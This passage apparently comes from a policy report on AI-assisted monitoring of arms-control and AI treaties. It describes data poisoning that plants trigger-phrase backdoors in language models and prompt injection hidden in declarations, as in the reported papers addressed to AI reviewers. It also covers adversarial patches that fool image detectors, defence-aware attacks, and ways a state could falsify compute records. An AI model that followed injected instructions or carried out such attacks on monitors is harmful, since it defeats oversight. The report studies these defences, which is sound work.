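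The attack also assumed that the attacker could change nearly a third of the training images and their labels, and later alter the images that the monitor examined. An inspected state could hardly do this to another country's satellite data. It might have a better chance if the monitoring side trained on a public dataset or started from a model trained by someone else. Dräger and colleagues point out that the cost of collecting images and training large networks encourages developers to do both.

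An attacker may need to poison far fewer than 30% of the training examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from institutions including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

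Planting 100 documents in the training data did not work, but planting 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process). Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write these documents freely and get them into the training data, but did not need to control anything else. Someone who publishes web pages may be able to do both.

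It is uncertain how far this applies to a treaty monitor. The models in the main experiments learned a crude behaviour, and a subtler one, such as judging a certain company's chip imports to be normal, might take more examples. Continued training on clean text also weakened the backdoors, though slowly. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones and processed text, not images. In the smaller of the two image collections, Dräger and colleagues' attack worked with only about 315 altered images, but these were 30% of the total. Their results don't show whether a few hundred would be enough in a much larger collection.

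Some systems keep learning from the data they check. *SATversary* (2025) examines software that identifies a satellite by small peculiarities in its radio signal. In the poisoning attack, the software gradually updates its stored examples with an attacker's messages until it accepts one transmitter as another. The attack took more steps when the software accepted only close matches, and it failed at the strictest settings. However, strict matching may also cause the software to reject genuine messages.

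The monitoring side can reduce these risks by collecting its own training images, having its own staff label them and keeping a record of where each came from. A fingerprint of the finished model will show whether someone later swapped or edited it, but not whether it already contained a backdoor. Developing the model jointly with a rival, which Vaynman suggests as a way to reassure both sides, would make these risks harder to reduce because the rival would help choose the training data.

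### Text planted in declarations

A treaty could produce more declarations, customs forms and company reports than analysts can read, so monitors may use language models to summarise them and look for contradictions. The model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. If a declaration contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Researchers call this prompt injection.

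In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 academic papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to judge them favourably, some in white text on a white background. This is evidence that some authors tried to manipulate AI reviewers, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded. No published experiment seems to have tested hidden instructions in treaty declarations.

Planted text can also consist of ordinary false statements. The model may combine the declaration with news reports and company websites, where a state can plant supporting stories. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* recounts that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to secret intelligence and public data. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the error, but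 an adversary might cause a similar one by planting false information.

A treaty can limit hidden instructions by requiring declarations as numbers in fixed fields, with little room for free text. The operator can also convert each document to an image of the printed page, so that the model reads only what a person would see. Neither measure stops an instruction in plain view, so it is more important that the model cannot dismiss a case by itself. Ordinary software can compare the declared number of chips with import records, and the wording of the declaration will not change the result.

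Hiding an instruction in a declaration also carries a risk for the state. If the state signed the declaration digitally, it cannot later deny having sent the hidden instruction. An analyst who finds the instruction has better evidence of intent than most camouflage provides.

### What false AI workload records would have to match

A state with a declared AI data centre could use some of its chips for prohibited training and record the time as permitted work. Scher and Thiergart describe a safeguard in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors check the entries. The state must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

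A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has about 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size needs about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the month's total, and only 0.4% in a centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could therefore hide a run over the limit by slightly exaggerating how long its permitted jobs took.

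False records would have to match the number of chips inspectors have counted and the electricity the site has used. Power meters make it difficult to claim that busy chips were idle. They are much less useful for showing what the chips were calculating, because permitted and prohibited work may use similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power data alone could reliably distinguish the two kinds of work when a state is trying to deceive the monitor.

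The records would also have to match the data moving between chips. Baker and colleagues propose intercepting this traffic with network taps that both sides have examined, then comparing it with the declared work. The taps would need strong protection because the traffic could expose a company's trade secrets.

Finally, the declared work would have to produce the declared result. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If 4% of the pieces are invented, 50 checks would miss all of them about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰), and 100 checks less than 2% of the time.

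This check works less well if the state, instead of inventing jobs, adds 4% to the recorded duration of every real one. Each piece then gives the right result but finishes slightly sooner than recorded. The state could blame the difference on slow software or faulty equipment. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a job should run as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to pass such partial checks.

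A chip could sign its own records, but this has the same weakness as a signed camera image. One proposal would have chips prove their location by answering messages from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The state can delay a reply but not speed it up. But if it extracts the chip's private key, another device close to the server can answer in the chip's place.

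Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade most of these technical checks until researchers make substantial progress, and recommend combining the checks with interviews and whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintained the chips may know that the register is false even when its figures are consistent. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology if states agree to the extra access.

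## Which defences hold up?

The operator of an automated monitor can make the model harder to fool, or design the rest of the monitoring system so that fooling the model is not enough. Researchers have often tested the first kind of defence, mostly on photographs of people and everyday objects, but rarely the second, which probably matters more against a state.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its lessons. At each step, the software works out which change to an image would most increase the model's error, and then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed image. In symbols, it looks for the weights *w* that minimise

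E[ max *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *δ* is a change to it within a set limit, and *L* measures the model's error. "Max" is the largest error any such change can cause, and E is the average of that error over the training images.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, 30 such models averaged 73% accuracy, about 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same designs. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1.6% of the brightness range, their average accuracy fell to 47%. Ordinary models usually score close to zero under such attacks.

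The loss of accuracy on ordinary images also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes a new method for training models to recognise where a photograph was taken, even when it has been attacked. The two models trained this way lost less than 5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and recognised 47% and 55% of attacked ones. Standard adversarial training did better on attacked photographs but lost 13 to 14 points on ordinary ones.

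For a treaty monitor, lower accuracy could mean more false alarms. In the earlier example, inspectors had 20 visits for about 105 alarms, and an 18% chance of catching a given illegal site. If adversarial training raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, there would be about 205 alarms and the chance would fall to 9%, the same drop that 100 decoys would cause.

Evidence from overhead images is scarce. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied a car detector for images from a fixed camera above a side street. They had only 780 training images, and adversarial training was unstable and gave poor results. Their alternative puts patches of random colours on the cars in the training images and blacks out everything around the cars. A last stage adds complete images, because the detector otherwise mistakes much of the background for cars.

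The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Operators usually set the alarm threshold at 0.5.

| Detector | No patch | Patch designed for the original detector | The same kind of patch, printed | Patch designed for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Trained further on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

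ARMOR is clearly better than the alternatives, but an average score of 0.62 still allows many misses. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues also varied their own attack in five ways, one at a time. Starting the design from random colours instead of an earlier patch lowered the average to 0.48. An attacker who combined several changes might lower it further.

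The method may also suit cars better than data centres. Blacking out the background trains the detector to ignore everything near the car, but the generators, cooling units and substation near a large building are often the best evidence of what it is. Someone would have to mark those objects in the training images too.

### Guarantees against small patches

Some defences guarantee that no patch below a given size can change the model's answer, whatever its pattern. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, does this by covering parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks are larger than the patch and overlap, so at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is.

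Suppose a model correctly labels a clean image "data centre" wherever the software puts two of these masks, and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the label to "warehouse". If the first mask covers the patch, the label is "data centre" wherever the second mask goes. If the first mask misses the patch, the label may still be "warehouse", but it changes when the second mask covers the patch. The software accepts only a label that stays the same under every second mask, so it must accept "data centre".

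*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser's guarantee held for 62% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. PatchCleanser's main drawback is computing time, because it has to run the model on each image with many pairs of masks.

CertMask, a method by Lyu and colleagues, uses one mask at a time. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, its formula requires 14 × 14 = 196 masked copies to cover every possible patch position once. The main tests covered each position six times, using 1,176 copies. They report a guarantee for 75.5% of the photographs and 84.5% accuracy on clean ones. When the copies disagree, CertMask accepts an answer that appears exactly as many times as there are masks certain to hide the patch. An attacker who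 made a wrong answer appear that many times would seem to defeat this rule, so the 75.5% should be treated with more caution than PatchCleanser's 62%.

Defences for object detectors can also provide guarantees. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which guarantees that a patch cannot hide certain objects and reduces performance on clean images by less than 1%.

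These percentages describe clean test images. In use, the operator doesn't know whether a new image already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking methods can never certify an image whose patch has changed the model's answer. The model gets the full image wrong and the copy with the patch hidden right, but certification requires the two answers to match. The paper's own method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these images, but it managed only 35.1% on ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide.

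A treaty monitor may be able to rely on software that guarantees a warning about a harmful patch, even if it can't guarantee the right answer, because an analyst can then look at the picture. Chan (2025) works on this kind of software in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*.

The guarantees are weakest for large buildings, where a state has the most room to paint. In a square image 300 metres wide, 2% of the area is a square about 42 metres wide, but a roof of 100 by 50 metres fills 5.6%. Masks big enough to cover a pattern on the whole roof would also cover the data centre, so the model could recognise it only from its surroundings.

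### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences come without a guarantee, and many have failed soon after publication. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them made it hard to calculate how the model's output depended on each pixel, which stopped the usual attack software but did not fix the model's weakness. The researchers replaced the step that blocked the calculation with a similar one that allowed it, or averaged over many runs if the defence used randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

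Defences have kept failing because designers tend to test them against existing attacks, while an attacker can study the finished defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to the defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models, the kind of model a monitor might use to read declarations.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94,000 images of people with patches, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. The detectors' average precision was 31% without a defence, and the three best defences raised it to about 76%. These results are for patches made without taking the defences into account. Patches designed to defeat the defences got past most of them.

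A defence called PAD, which finds patches and removes them, held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues think it did so because its complicated software makes the attacker's calculations difficult, and that another defence resisted attack because it uses randomness. Athalye and colleagues found ways round both obstacles in 2018, so a more persistent attacker might defeat these defences too. PAD also did badly in Wang and colleagues' aerial tests. The detector's average confidence fell to 0.30 or less, even though the designers had optimised the patch against the detector but not against PAD.

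Finding a patch did not always make it harmless, although Van Etten thought it would. The defence that located patches most accurately was not the one that best restored detection, and in physical tests PAD sometimes removed people along with the patches.

PAD also takes about 30 seconds for an image 416 pixels wide. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a country of 100,000 square kilometres would need about 6.4 million such images. One computer would take six years to process them, but a government could afford 1,000 computers, which would take just over two days.

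In the same study, two defences with guarantees reached about 69% average precision on one detector, compared with 87% for the best two without guarantees. However, the patches in that study were not designed to defeat the defences. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that no future attack can undo a guarantee while its assumptions about the patch hold. But an inspected state could break those assumptions by painting two patches, or one larger than assumed.

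### Sensors, timing and human review

Sensor fusion combines evidence from different kinds of sensor. The operator can give one model the optical, thermal and radar images together, so that it can use weak evidence from each. But if the model has learned to rely mainly on the optical image, a painted roof may still change its answer. The operator can instead use a separate model for each sensor and check whether their results disagree. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but releases ten megawatts of heat would then raise an alarm. No published experiment seems to have tested either arrangement on a large building disguised from several sensors at once.

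Unpredictable collection would help against the method India used at Pokhran, where crews could stop work before a satellite passed. Suppose a state works outdoors for six hours a day, always when it expects no satellite, and the monitoring side adds one radar image a week at a random hour. Each extra image has a 25% chance of showing the work, so the chance that at least one of four weekly images shows it is 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). Operators cannot easily change a satellite's orbit, but some satellites can tilt to photograph different places on the same pass, so a state that knows the orbit still doesn't know which sites the operator has chosen. Unpredictable collection helps little against a finished building whose disguise is always in place.

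The operator can also rotate several models, because a pattern that fools one may not fool the next, as with the decals by Shrestha and colleagues. Suppose a pattern fools three of five models. If the operator picks one at random for each new image, it has a 40% chance of detecting the site in the first image and a 78% chance within three images (1 − 0.6³). Running all five on every image would detect the site at once, but the operator would have to handle the false alarms from all five.

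Analysts who review only flagged images never see a site that a pattern has hidden from the software, so they could also check some unflagged sites. If they checked 200 of 9,900 unflagged sites at random each year, they would have a 2% annual chance of looking at a given hidden site. If electricity records narrowed the list to 500 sites with a large enough power supply, the chance would rise to 40%. They would still have to recognise what the building was.

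### Should other parties see the model?

Keeping the model secret makes evasion harder. But when the model's alarms lead to an accusation, the accused government cannot check whether the model was faulty, biased or rigged. Neither can the other parties, who may have to vote on an inspection.

Secrecy also means that fewer people look for the model's weaknesses. Cryptographers normally assume that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they keep only a short key secret, and they can replace the key if someone steals it. A neural network has no such key, so if a spy copies the network, the operator has to train a new one. Disguises designed to fool the old network may still fool the new one.

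The parties have a stronger claim to examine the model when its alarms have legal force under the treaty. If analysts use the alarms only to decide where to look, the accusing government can present the pictures, as American officials did with al-Kibar, and leave the model out of the argument. But if the treaty grants extra inspections when the number of alarms rises, for example, the parties have good reason to demand a full examination.

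Governments could share one model whose design everyone can inspect, while each keeps secret models of its own. A state trying to deceive them would know how to fool the shared model but could not be sure of fooling the others. The nuclear test-ban treaty works somewhat like this, in that members receive data from a common network and judge for themselves what caused an event, with the help of any national sensors they have.

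Harack and colleagues list keeping the infrastructure transparent and the content of tests secret among good practices. For image analysis, all parties could examine the model and the test procedure, while each prepares its own secret set of images of disguised buildings. The developer could not then tune the model to pass the test.

### What several layers and several years add up to

Suppose four layers of monitoring each detect half of all violations. If they work independently, all four miss only 6% of violations (0.5⁴), so together they detect 94%. But if a single measure by the state, such as putting the site underground, defeats three of the layers, only the fourth can detect anything, and the detection rate falls to 50%.

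False alarms add up as well. If each layer independently flags 1% of innocent sites, an operator who follows up every alarm will have to look at about 394 of 10,000 such sites (1 − 0.99⁴). The operator could instead wait until two layers agree:

| Rule for an alarm | Detection if all four layers work | Detection if the state defeats three | False alarms among 10,000 innocent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
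| Any one layer | 94% | 50% | 394 |
| At least two layers | 69% | 0% | 6 |

Requiring layers to agree before raising an alarm almost eliminates false alarms, but a state that can defeat three layers can then avoid detection entirely. One compromise would be to let a single layer trigger a cheap response, such as collecting more images, but require two to agree before an inspection.

Time helps in a similar way. A 30% chance of detection each year becomes 83% over five years if the years are independent (1 − 0.7⁵), but they may not be. Suppose half of the hidden sites have poor disguises and a 60% chance of detection each year, while the other half have perfect disguises. The average for the first year is still 30%, but after five years it is only 49%, because the monitor has found nearly all the poorly disguised sites and none of the others. New sensors, models and informants make later years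 more independent of earlier ones, so they add much more than repeating the same search.

### Two layered designs for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues propose six layers for checking large-scale AI computing. They describe the layers as largely independent and think each could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness against a deceiving state |
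|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records the chips keep of their own work | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides must be able to trust the devices |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | A few loyal people may be enough to run the project |
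| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The design assumes that states are determined to conceal violations. It covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Smaller violations are outside its scope, such as the network of 34 small sites in Rahman's simulation, which would have at most 544 H100-equivalents.

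The layers may also be less independent than they seem. A hidden data centre has no network taps or power meters, so it evades both of those layers, and perhaps the chip layer too. A state that selects loyal staff and threatens their families weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues recognise that hidden sites are a separate problem, and require any complete system to check for them.

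Harack and colleagues make harsher assumptions about technology. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with hardly any loss of efficiency, unlike in Rahman's simulation, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. Monitors would therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work. Even an honest state would then have reasons to refuse inspectors access, so their plan relies on hardware that can prove a claim about a computation without revealing its contents. They regard every tool as imperfect and expect states to combine several. A plan that works under these assumptions should also work if the technology or politics turn out easier, but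 it needs special equipment in far more places.

### Test beds, prizes and deception trials

Neither design has been tested against a team trying to beat it. In 2026 the American think tank IFP proposed a consortium of government and industry to build and test the technology. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it at the time. The consortium would provide test beds, which are AI hardware on which researchers could try out monitoring devices, tamper with them and break them. A single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP thinks an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

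IFP suggests small prizes for well-defined problems, such as using power readings to work out what kind of job a data centre is running. It also proposes a larger contest in which each team would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt and run real AI work on it. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. A pilot data centre would follow, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade its monitoring.

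Unlike an ordinary demonstration, the contest would reward people for finding weaknesses. But every team would know where the other clusters were, so the contest would test whether teams could detect false accounts of known computers, but not whether they could find hidden ones. IFP leaves that search to intelligence agencies, which would use satellites, infrared sensors, human sources and chip sales records.

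In a similar trial for satellite monitoring, a team could disguise permitted buildings without telling the analysts where they were. The trial would need many buildings to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a monitor detected all 20 of 20 disguised sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Showing a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence would require detecting all 59 of 59 sites. Painting 59 large roofs would be expensive, so most trials would probably use simulated images or smaller objects, which would raise the same doubts about transfer as the patch experiments. The result would also apply only to the kinds of disguise the team had thought of.
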